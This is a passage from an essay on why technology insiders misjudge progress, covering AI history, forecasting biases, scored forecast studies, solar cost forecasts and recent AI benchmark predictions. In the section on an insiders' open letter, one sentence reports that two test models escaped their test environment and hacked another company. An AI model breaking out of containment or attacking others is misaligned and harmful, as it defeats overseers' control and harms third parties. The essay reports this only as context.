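The panel mostly supports Muehlhauser's view that the second wave was about narrow products. John McDermott said that customers often imagined a smaller role for a system than he did. But Chandrasekaran recalled that five years earlier AI researchers "used to go around talking about" cloning the human mind. That would have been around 1979, so some researchers had not learned the lesson of the first winter.

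### The semantic web

A smaller wave followed in the 2000s. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and two colleagues described a "semantic web" in Scientific American. Website owners would label their information in a form that programs could interpret, so that "clinic", "opening hours" and "accepts this insurance" meant the same thing everywhere. In their main example, software agents arranged a course of physiotherapy for a woman by comparing clinics, checking her insurance and fitting the appointments around her children's schedules.

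The plan had the same weakness as expert systems, because people had to write down the knowledge and keep it up to date. Website owners had little reason to do this work while no agents existed to use the labels, and some would have had reason to lie. In 2006 Berners-Lee and two co-authors conceded that the idea remained largely unrealised. A reduced version caught on after 2011, when the big search engines agreed on a set of labels and began showing labelled recipes and opening hours in their results.

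People seldom list the semantic web among AI's failures, perhaps because no prominent industry collapsed with it. Its standards worked, but the predictions for it were wrong, mainly about scale and timing, as they were for the internet grocers and toy shops of the same period.

### The revival

By the 1990s AI had many modest uses that attracted little attention. *Artificial Intelligence*, a trade account from around 1994, describes machine translation as remarkably successful on restricted text such as company manuals. But MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) reports that at a panel that May, several of AI's founders harshly criticised the field's lack of progress over recent decades. Minsky asked why there were no robots to send in to repair Japan's damaged nuclear reactors.

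Seventeen months later a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and funding for the field surged again. The network, an eight-layer descendant of the perceptron, had learned from over a million labelled photographs. Similar methods soon transformed translation. Google switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016, fifty years after ALPAC. These networks learned from huge numbers of translated sentences, so nobody had to write down facts such as what fits inside a pen.

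Most of the abilities the founders predicted arrived decades late and by methods they had not expected. Even Deep Blue won at chess mainly by examining up to 200 million positions a second, whereas Simon and Newell had hoped to imitate the few lines a human player considers. Shannon came closer in 1961, when he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new kind of machine, in which no single component had a simple function and groups of components did the work together. This describes a neural network fairly well. He also warned that such a machine might be very hard to invent.

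By October 2026, the forecast about theorems looked modest. OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI, October 2026). The company cautioned that the others could contain errors (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, The Next Web, October 2026). AI has also improved quickly on unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7 per cent on novel tasks that people can solve completely, and 99.9 per cent with memory aids designed by OpenAI (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026). The best score in March was about 0.5 per cent. Simon's forecast that machines would do any human work has still not come true, 46 years after it fell due. A person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour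 tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed successfully (*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, Help Net Security, September 2026).

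## Why might people close to a technology overrate it, or doubt it more than others do?

Herbert Simon had no money invested in artificial intelligence, yet his forecasts were decades too early, so money can't be the whole reason insiders overrate their technology. Enthusiasts may be more likely to enter a field, and most people underestimate how long their own projects will take. But the people who work on a technology also see its faults first, which should make them more doubtful than the managers and customers who rely on it.

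### Who enters a field

Someone who thinks intelligent machines are 200 years away is unlikely to spend a career trying to build them. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this selection probably makes AI researchers' forecasts too early. In its model, a person's view depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on unrelated things, such as general optimism. If optimists are more likely to enter the field, the average forecast in the field will be earlier than that of equally well-informed people chosen at random.

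The effect can be large even if the field isn't very selective. Suppose that equally informed people would give dates for human-level AI that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ years, and that the more optimistic half become AI researchers. The researchers' average date is then earlier than the whole group's by

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.8\,\sigma.$$

If $\sigma$ is 25 years, the difference is 20 years, although nobody has reasoned any worse than anyone else.

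AI Impacts looked for such differences in a collection of public predictions assembled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who aim to match the whole range of human abilities, had a median predicted date about two decades earlier than that of other AI researchers. Those other researchers were several decades more optimistic than people outside the field, and futurists were slightly more optimistic than the AGI researchers.

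This is the order we'd expect if optimists are more likely to enter the field, but the samples are tiny. For the period since 2000, the collection has only 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. One or two more statements could move some of these medians by years. The statements also aren't a random sample of each group's opinions, because a researcher who has no idea when human-level AI will arrive has little reason to publish a date.

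AI Impacts concedes that expertise could explain the two-decade gap between AGI researchers' forecasts and their colleagues', since AGI researchers may know something the others don't. It treats the gap as a rough upper limit on selection bias. That is reasonable if expertise makes people more optimistic or has no effect. If expertise makes them more cautious, the selection bias could be larger than the gap, because the caution would offset part of the bias. A better study would ask students for their forecasts before they chose a specialty and again ten years later.

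Researchers in the field make most published forecasts, so the forecasts may be biased overall even if each group's opinions are recorded accurately. AI Impacts found that 80 per cent of the surveys it knew of targeted AI or AGI researchers.

### Planning one's own project

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when similar projects have run late. People usually estimate by imagining the steps and adding up the time, which leaves out problems they haven't foreseen. If a plan has twenty steps, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of staying on schedule, the chance that they all do is about 36 per cent ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$).

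Kahneman was once on a team writing a school course on decision-making. The members privately estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked one member, an expert on such courses, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. His own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, even though he already knew this. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

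In a study published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to take 34 days on average, but took 55. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of only 49 days. In the same series of studies, people did not underestimate how long other people's tasks would take.

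That last finding suggests that insiders will be too optimistic about their own project but more realistic about a rival's. But a thesis is a small project with a known method, whereas nobody in 1957 could list the steps to human-level AI. The planning fallacy probably explains more of the error in forecasts like those for American nuclear plants. Utilities had a design and a schedule, and still underestimated the cost when a plant was nearly complete.

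### Promising to win money and allies

Competition for grants can produce optimistic promises even if every researcher is honest. Suppose ten equally capable teams estimate what a project will cost, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The lowest of the ten estimates will typically be about 31 per cent too low, so a funder who always chooses the lowest estimate will keep seeing overruns. Teams that understand this also have a reason to lower their estimates on purpose.

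For *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) interviewed people involved in several kinds of medical research. One biotechnology researcher told them that people were "hawking up for money" and that the pressure was to hype. Brown and Michael point out that the people who make the promises often don't suffer the consequences of breaking them. A company's founders gain as soon as its shares rise, while investors, patients and public bodies bear most of the losses if the treatment fails years later.

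People developing a new technology also need help from others. A new medical treatment, for example, needs a surgeon willing to try it, a regulator to write rules for it, and a supplier to build equipment that nobody else wants yet. Brown and Michael argue that the more uncertain a field is, the more its leaders need to talk about breakthroughs to hold such a group together. If they are right, big public promises may be evidence that a field's leaders have doubts they don't share.

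### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociologists Harro van Lente and Arie Rip showed how a promise can help bring about what it predicts. At first an engineer says only that a technology could do something useful. If enough companies and officials accept this, they put it on their agendas and start asking exactly what the technology must do, who will develop it and by when. The possibility then becomes a requirement, because anyone who ignores it risks falling behind. Funders set aside money for the work, and its results become the basis for new promises.

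Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993) makes this conversion its central claim and illustrates it with the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. In 1986 Japan proposed its system as a world standard. European governments and manufacturers responded with a rival programme, largely because they feared losing the market for television sets. Both systems relied on analogue broadcasting. American engineers then showed that digital broadcasting would work better, and Europe gave up its own system in 1993. High-definition television proved feasible, as promised, and eventually became normal, but most viewers didn't get it until the 2000s, through a technology the early leaders hadn't planned to use.

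Computer chips are a more successful example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Chipmakers and their suppliers later built a similar pace into shared plans, and each company invested assuming the others would keep up. Moore showed foresight, but the industry was also using his forecast as a schedule.

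*The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021) likewise describes promises as a way to make a technology seem necessary and to coordinate the many people it depends on. For example, France's state utility kept building reactors after electricity demand had fallen well short of the forecast they were based on.

Accepting one promise can also leave other possibilities without supporters. A British regulator told Brown and Michael that the committee overseeing animal-to-human transplants included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because everyone had expected the field to transplant whole organs. If animal cells turned out to be more useful for treating the brain, the committee would have lacked the right expertise.

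A promise that is too vague may delay its own fulfilment. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* examines two areas of nanotechnology, drug delivery and electronics made from organic materials or spread over large surfaces. Open-ended promises were effective in policy debates, but companies were reluctant to invest because nobody had said clearly what customers would want, and each company waited for another to go first. Coordination also can't rescue a technology that doesn't work, as Utah found when it opened a cold fusion institute.

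### The certainty trough

All these pressures push insiders towards optimism, but Donald MacKenzie found a reason to expect the opposite from some insiders when he studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles.

An inertial guidance system measures a missile's acceleration and uses it to calculate speed and position without any external signal. If an instrument misreads acceleration by a hundred-thousandth of the strength of gravity during a five-minute burn, the missile's speed will be wrong by about three centimetres a second, and after 25 minutes of coasting it will be roughly 45 metres off course. Engineers could measure accuracy in test flights, but American missiles flew west across the Pacific in tests and would have flown north over the Arctic in a war. The people who built and tested the systems knew how much they were assuming when they used test results to predict wartime accuracy.

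MacKenzie's "certainty trough" is a curve that plots uncertainty against distance from the work of producing knowledge about a technology, so people at the bottom of the trough are the most certain. These people, such as programme managers and officers who have to plan around the technology, are committed to it but rely on what others tell them about it. Uncertainty is fairly high among the people who produce the knowledge, and often highest among people who feel alienated from the programme or prefer a rival technology.

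In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) contrasts this pattern with the simpler expectation that people trust a technology more the better they know it. Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate, supported bombers and made the missiles' unproven accuracy a campaign issue. Others used the same uncertainty to argue for larger warheads or for cancelling a new missile. People at the far end of the curve may therefore doubt a technology more because of what they want than because of what they know.

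The evidence for the curve is suggestive but thin. MacKenzie describes it as schematic, and his chapter on it is only five pages long. The curve rests on historical and sociological studies, so it has no scale for comparing an engineer's doubts with a senator's. It also doesn't show whose certainty was justified. If the missiles were as accurate as the officers believed, the engineers were too cautious, but nobody has carried out the test that would settle this. Rickover's complaint about confident designers of paper reactors fits the curve well, but it adds another striking case rather than a measurement.

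### Transplants from pigs

Brown and Michael applied MacKenzie's idea to xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or cells into people. In the early 1990s, researchers hoped to engineer pigs whose organs the human immune system would tolerate, and a leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. The main obstacle was hyperacute rejection, in which the body attacks a new organ within minutes or hours. A commercial researcher recalled that people had expected pig organs to behave much like human ones once they overcame this problem, but they then encountered other immune barriers.

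About ten years after the excitement over pig organs, Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives, and held focus groups with the public. They also asked some interviewees about stem cells, which had become the new hope. A researcher at the Roslin Institute, known for its work on cloning, predicted that stem cells would hit the "same brick walls" as pig organs. A kidney surgeon thought stem cells would advance quite quickly because using them didn't go against nature, as putting a pig's kidney into a person did. The chair of a national patients' organisation said kidney patients believed that stem cells had overtaken pig organs.

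The Roslin researcher was the closest of the three to laboratory work and the most doubtful, as MacKenzie's curve predicts. He was also right about kidneys, since stem cells still haven't replaced donated ones. Pig organs have come further than the disappointed interviewees expected. Surgeons put a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient in January 2022, and formal trials of pig kidneys began in 2025, nearly thirty years after the date the British company had given.

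Brown and Michael call their material a "small fieldwork snapshot" and quote only six interviewees, who already knew about the disappointment when they described what they had believed a decade earlier. The kidney surgeon fits the theory especially poorly. The surgeon had done immunological work on xenotransplantation, so would seem to belong near the doubtful end of the curve, but admitted to not having realised "it was going to be a long haul". Brown and Michael instead treat the surgeon as a potential user of the research.

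Two changes to MacKenzie's model have been proposed. The first is that the trough narrows over time, because repeated failures leave fewer people certain. This is plausible and fits what the interviewees remembered. The second is that a scientist can have two roles, doubting the technology as a researcher and promoting it as an entrepreneur. This is probably true of many scientists, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any doubt can be attributed to the first role and any confidence to the second. To test the theory fairly, someone would have to assign scientists to roles before asking for their opinions.

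### Insiders who sound the alarm

A press release won't reveal what a scientist believes if she is doubtful in private and confident in public. Anonymous answers are better evidence, and so are choices that cost money, such as Pons and Fleischmann's decision to spend their own savings on cold fusion. Public warnings from insiders are also worth examining, because we wouldn't expect people who say only what will sell a product to call it dangerous.

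More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" this work. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

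One reading is that the letter is credible because it goes against the signatories' interests, since many of them would probably lose money if governments slowed AI down. The blogger thezvi, who endorses the letter, says in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it shows many employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are terrified of the result. Some of the personal comments published with the letter support him. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that progress had surprised her "again and again" however often she updated her predictions. By her account, she had underestimated how fast the technology would advance, whereas insiders more often overestimate it.

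A signature is only good evidence of worry if people who aren't worried are much less likely to sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of worried employees sign and 3 per cent of the others do. A signature then multiplies the odds that an employee is worried by ten. If the employer's approval raises the share of unworried employees who sign to 15 per cent, a signature only doubles the odds.

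Many signatories had their employer's approval. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the idea of being able to pace AI development. Meta declined to comment, so signing may have been riskier for its staff.

The letter's wording also made it easy to sign. thezvi praises it for asking only for preparations and for not spelling out the worst dangers, so that people with different views could support it. But this makes a signature weaker evidence of what the signer expects. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

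The warning can also be read as a kind of advertisement. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science and technology studies, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts developers' extravagant claims and turns them into prophecies of doom. Horning, in *The postman always rings twice*, describes one of Vinsel's examples, critics of social media who repeated the industry's doubtful claims about how well its advertising manipulates people. Saying that targeted advertisements control minds helps to sell them. Other writers have since applied the word to fears of all-powerful AI, which Horning thinks distract from more pressing problems such as automation and biased data. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* describes talk of ruin as "what people tell you when they're selling something".

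The letter could work this way. An investor who reads that AI companies may soon automate their own research might well want to buy shares in them. The leading companies could also benefit from international rules that slowed their competitors.

However, Vinsel coined the word for critics who repeat a company's claims, so it applies only loosely to employees who warn about their own work. It also describes a warning's effect rather than its motive, and a sincere warning can still be good publicity. Salespeople don't usually ask governments for the means to slow down their product. The timing was also poor for an advertisement. Gold notes that OpenAI had disclosed the previous week that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company.

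Many of the signatories probably meant what they signed, given the comments and the lack of an obvious commercial benefit to most of them. But they could still be wrong, and the selection effect applies to them too. People who expect AI to become very powerful soon may join an AI company out of excitement, fear, or both. If so, the enthusiasts and the alarmed could share a mistaken belief about how fast the technology will advance.

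### What each explanation predicts

Most of these explanations predict that insiders will be too optimistic, so we can't tell from the average error which is right. They differ on who will be wrong, on which questions, and in front of which audiences.

| Explanation | Prediction | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection into the field | Insiders expect success sooner than equally informed outsiders, even in private | Ask the same people before and after they enter the field |
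| Planning fallacy | People are too early about their own projects but not about other people's | Compare forecasts for one's own project and a rival's |
| Pressure to promise | Public forecasts are more optimistic than anonymous ones, especially when money is at stake | Ask the same people in public and in confidence |
| Promises become requirements | Specific promises come true more often when supporters control the money and the schedule | Compare funded, dated targets with vague ones |
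| Certainty trough | Core researchers give wider ranges than managers, investors and committed users | Compare ranges by role, with roles assigned in advance |
| Criti-hype | Forecasts of harm exaggerate the technology's power as much as forecasts of benefit do | Score both kinds of forecast for the same technology |

Selection and the certainty trough could both be right about core researchers, though their predictions may seem opposed. A researcher might expect a technology in 2040, give or take twenty years, while the company's sales director expects it in 2045, give or take two. The researcher is more optimistic about the date but much less sure of it. Scoring only the central dates would miss the difference in certainty.

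## How accurate are insiders' forecasts when they are scored?

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. The list included widespread business use of computers and human hibernation for months or years. Because the list was long and had a deadline, later researchers could score all of it, including the forgotten predictions. This avoids the selection effect of relying on famous cases such as cold fusion.

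### The list for the year 2000

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found that fewer than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener predicted in *The Year 2000* had arrived on time. Eight judges from industry and universities rated each prediction from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking). A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 per cent met this standard, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

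About 80 per cent of the predictions about computers and communications were accurate, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so forecasters only had to assume that this would continue.

Whether Kahn and Wiener were overconfident depends on how sure they were. They wrote that one could find a "responsible opinion" arguing that each innovation was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that 90 to 95 of the 100 would happen. He points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have given everything on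 the main list a better than 83 per cent chance. If so, they were far too confident. But they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, so they may have been less sure than the list suggests.

Kahn and Wiener's method could have produced a poor score even if most of the experts they relied on were sensible. If an innovation makes the list because one responsible person thinks it very likely, the list will contain the most optimistic respectable opinion on each subject. Kahn and Wiener were also generalists at a think tank, the Hudson Institute. Their score is therefore weak evidence about the engineers working on satellites or new materials.

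### Checking forecasts in bulk

The US Department of Defense paid for a much larger check, which Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, reported in 2012. Her team extracted 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a random guess. The study extended an earlier one that had verified 310 forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) describes that earlier study.

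Fye and colleagues allowed a margin of error that grew with the length of the forecast. If someone made a forecast in year $t_0$ for year $t_f$, and the event happened in year $t_a$, the forecast succeeded when

$$|t_a - t_f| \leq 0.3\,(t_f - t_0).$$

A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would count as successful if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, but only 14 per cent of longer ones.

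Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while extrapolating from numerical data was the best way to predict when. Simon and Newell's chess forecast fits this pattern, since a computer did beat the world champion, but thirty years later than they predicted.

The most surprising finding is that events were as likely to arrive earlier than forecast as later. This is weaker evidence against optimistic bias than it seems, because timing errors leave out events that never happened. Suppose that of 100 forecast events, 30 arrive early, 30 arrive late and 40 still haven't happened after their forecast dates. Early and late arrivals are equally common, but 70 of the forecasts were too optimistic. These studies also leave out inventions that nobody forecast, which makes forecasters look less pessimistic than they were. The finding does show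 that when insiders are right about feasibility, their dates aren't always too early.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) was a follow-up for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust forecasts ten or more years ahead. Mullins checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents against outcomes, and 152 of them (35 per cent) succeeded under the same 30 per cent rule. Late and early errors were again about equally common. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead did as well as those for ten years, which conflicts with the steep decline in accuracy that Fye and colleagues found.

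In the follow-up, forecasts about technology succeeded 37 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for population and 18 per cent for the economy. These figures don't show that people who forecast technology are unusually bad at it.

Mullins found that forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time and those based on expert opinion only 16 per cent. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the second figure is weaker evidence against experts than it looks. Some of the report's predictions were also hard to interpret. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the American army had already introduced one, the bazooka, in 1942.

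Muehlhauser, who commissioned the follow-up, found it hard to learn much from it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), he explains that old forecasts are often too vague to check and rarely state a probability. He also doubts the comparison with random guessing, since it is unclear what a random guess would be for a question such as when satellites will relay data at a certain speed. Without probabilities, a researcher can count how often forecasters were right but can't tell whether they were overconfident.

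### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They collected 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a formal report and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated the accuracy of each prediction from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

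Much of the gap between this 76 per cent and the 14 per cent for Fye's long-range forecasts probably comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as true if, by 2020, a system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered even experimental use. If someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain drone in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as true. Fye's rule would allow this prediction an error of seven and a half years either way, so it would fail because its date was fifteen years too late.

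Kott and Perconti's study is good evidence that these writers were usually right about feasibility, but weak evidence about timing. It also leaves out technologies that the writers failed to predict, which Kott and Perconti consider a more serious limitation than the difficulty of interpreting old forecasts. The judges worked for the Army and gave their verdicts by 2018, before the forecasts were due. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) again put accuracy at 76 per cent or better, depending on how accuracy is defined.

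### Comparing insiders with other people

Albright, Fye, Mullins, and Kott and Perconti all scored forecasts, but none of them asked insiders and outsiders the same questions. Kott and Perconti used sources ranging from Army officers to a journalist, but they declined to compare them, partly because it seemed unfair to grade a novelist on accuracy. Two of the documents in Mullins's follow-up came from NASA and concerned space technology, so insiders were forecasting their own field. Of the 65 forecasts in those two documents, 34 (52 per cent) succeeded, compared with about a third in the other documents. But NASA forecast different things from the other forecasters, relied partly on numerical trends, and had some control over which space technologies the government developed.

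Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by American experts and non-experts. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were in the process of doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference, which suggests that insiders were no worse than anyone else. If this still holds, an electrical engineer's view of electric cars deserves no more trust than a chemist's.

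Experts may still be more optimistic than other people. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of health technology forecasts, describes Gunther Tichy's analysis of large surveys in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. Respondents who rated themselves most knowledgeable about a subject tended to be more optimistic about it than those who claimed somewhat less knowledge. This fits the idea that optimists are more likely to enter a field, but it doesn't show which group was more accurate.

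A more recent study suggests that expertise helps on some long-range questions. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts of world politics, up to 25 years ahead, that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists did better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. These specialists studied weapons programmes rather than built them, so they resemble informed outsiders more than core researchers.

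### Solar power and the cost of energy

Energy offers a stricter test because researchers can compare forecast costs with actual ones. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of forecast for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. One kind came from surveys of experts. The researchers generated the other from simple formulas, using only data available when the forecasts began.

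One formula was Moore's law, which in this setting means that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The other was Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright and not the brothers who built the first aeroplane. It relates cost to experience. If $x$ is the total amount produced so far and $C$ is the cost, then

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b},$$

so each doubling of production cuts the cost by the same fraction, $1 - 2^{-b}$. For solar panels that fraction has been roughly 20 per cent.

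The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central estimates were closer to it. But both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market changes had transformed the energy business in ways that neither method captured.

Solar power is the clearest example of excessive caution. Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, compared what happened between 2010 and 2020 with 2,905 projections from the large models that researchers use to study cuts in greenhouse gases. On average, the projections had the cost of solar power falling by 2.6 per cent a year, and none had it falling by more than 6 per cent. It actually fell by about 15 per cent a year. Over a decade the average projection and the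 outcome come to reductions of

$$1 - 0.974^{10} \approx 23\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 80\%.$$

Even at 6 per cent a year, the cost would have fallen by only 46 per cent.

Much of the error came from underestimating how many panels people would install. World solar capacity grew about eighteenfold in the 2010s, or a little over four doublings. If costs fall 20 per cent with each doubling, Wright's law predicts a total fall of about 60 per cent. Someone who knew in 2010 how much capacity was coming could have used this calculation to make a much better forecast, but nobody knew. Cheaper panels also led people to install more of them, so a forecaster who was too cautious about cost would tend to be too cautious about capacity.

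Many of the people who made these projections modelled the whole energy system and may have known solar manufacturing only at second hand, so their error doesn't show that solar engineers were equally cautious. But Meng and colleagues used surveys of people with expertise in the technologies, and their cost forecasts were also too high. Wind experts seem to have made a similar error. Costs fell so much in the five years between two surveys that the experts lowered their forecasts of future costs, and they now predicted a further fall of 37 to 49 per cent by 2050, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*.

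Experts can have good reasons not to sound too hopeful. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy policy, told Quartz in *Is solar power getting cheaper* that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict a fall of 80 per cent in ten years, even though solar had already achieved one. Start-ups looking for investors face the opposite pressure. A university researcher who advises a government may lose more by seeming gullible than by being too cautious. Gambhir's explanation is an informed opinion, not a measurement, but it would help explain why *Clean technology cost projections* still describes many forecasts for solar power and batteries as too pessimistic.

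These forecasters worked in the same broad industry as the American utilities that had expected nuclear plants to cost about a third of their actual cost. But solar panels, unlike large reactors, are made in factories that can improve the design every year. If a government had responded to the nuclear overruns by adding a large margin to every energy cost forecast, its solar forecasts would have been even less accurate.

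### Rutherford and Wilbur Wright

Some insiders have underestimated technologies that they helped to create. In a 1908 speech in France, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for fifty years". The brothers flew in 1903, and Wilbur said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since.

Wright made the remark after a disappointing season of glider tests, and we know of it only because he told the story himself seven years later. He also kept building gliders and spent the next winter testing wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, which he would hardly have done if he really thought success was fifty years away. The remark was probably more an expression of short-lived discouragement than a considered forecast.

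Ernest Rutherford's case is more disputed. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and, by his own account, was annoyed enough to start thinking about the problem. He soon saw how neutrons might sustain a chain reaction, and nine years later Fermi's reactor was running in Chicago.

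Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, was right that firing protons at atoms was a hopeless way to generate power. Most of the protons missed, so the apparatus used far more energy than it released. His speech is usually read as completely wrong, but its error was to be much too sweeping about methods that nobody had yet thought of. Szilard's idea depended on neutrons, which a colleague of Rutherford's had discovered only the year before.

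Rutherford may not have been sincere, either. The historian John Jenkin has argued that he privately suspected nuclear energy could be important and played it down in public. Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, recalled Rutherford advising him to keep an eye on the subject because it might one day matter for the country's defence. Rutherford had also said during the First World War that he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people could live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the "moonshine" remark was less hopeful than what Rutherford believed, which is the opposite of hype. But he could have suspected that nuclear energy might matter one day and still thought it unlikely, so this evidence doesn't prove that he was hiding his real opinion.

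Enrico Fermi's doubts about a nuclear chain reaction show why it helps to ask for a number. In 1939 he called it a "remote possibility", and when a colleague asked what he meant, he said perhaps 10 per cent. The reaction was later achieved, but this doesn't show that he was too doubtful, because events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. We would need many such estimates from him to judge that.

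Famous mistaken dismissals are a biased sample of experts' forecasts, just as famous hype is. People usually quote Rutherford and Wright to show that experts are too quick to call things impossible, but few people collect correct dismissals, such as those by nuclear physicists who rejected cold fusion in 1989.

### Artificial intelligence in the 2020s

In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI systems would do on standard tests. They expected the best system to score about 13 per cent on competition mathematics problems by June 2022. It scored 50 per cent, far outside the range they had considered plausible. Progress was also faster than they expected on a broad test of knowledge, but slightly slower on a test of resistance to images designed to fool a computer. Steinhardt wrote that he had expected less progress than the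 forecasters did, and he thought the typical researcher in his field had expected even less. If he was right about his colleagues, insiders expected less progress than informed outsiders did and were less accurate.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events, answered the same questions. One was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave this an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. It happened in July 2025. Across four such tests of AI, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 per cent, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent.

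The insiders were therefore too cautious, but less so than skilled outsiders. Four related questions can't show how well either group judges its own uncertainty, because one unexpected burst of progress would make the forecasts on all four wrong. The same participants were too optimistic about some other technologies, including hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which stayed more expensive than they had predicted.

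The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reports that its median AI expert again appears to be underestimating progress, judging from recent results on benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems. This is an early indication, and the forecasts could still prove right if progress slows before their deadlines. Coding benchmarks also usually consist of separate problems with tests that check the answer, while a working programmer has to find out what the customer wants and maintain the program for years. A model that beats an expert's forecast on such a benchmark may therefore have improved less as a programmer than its score suggests.

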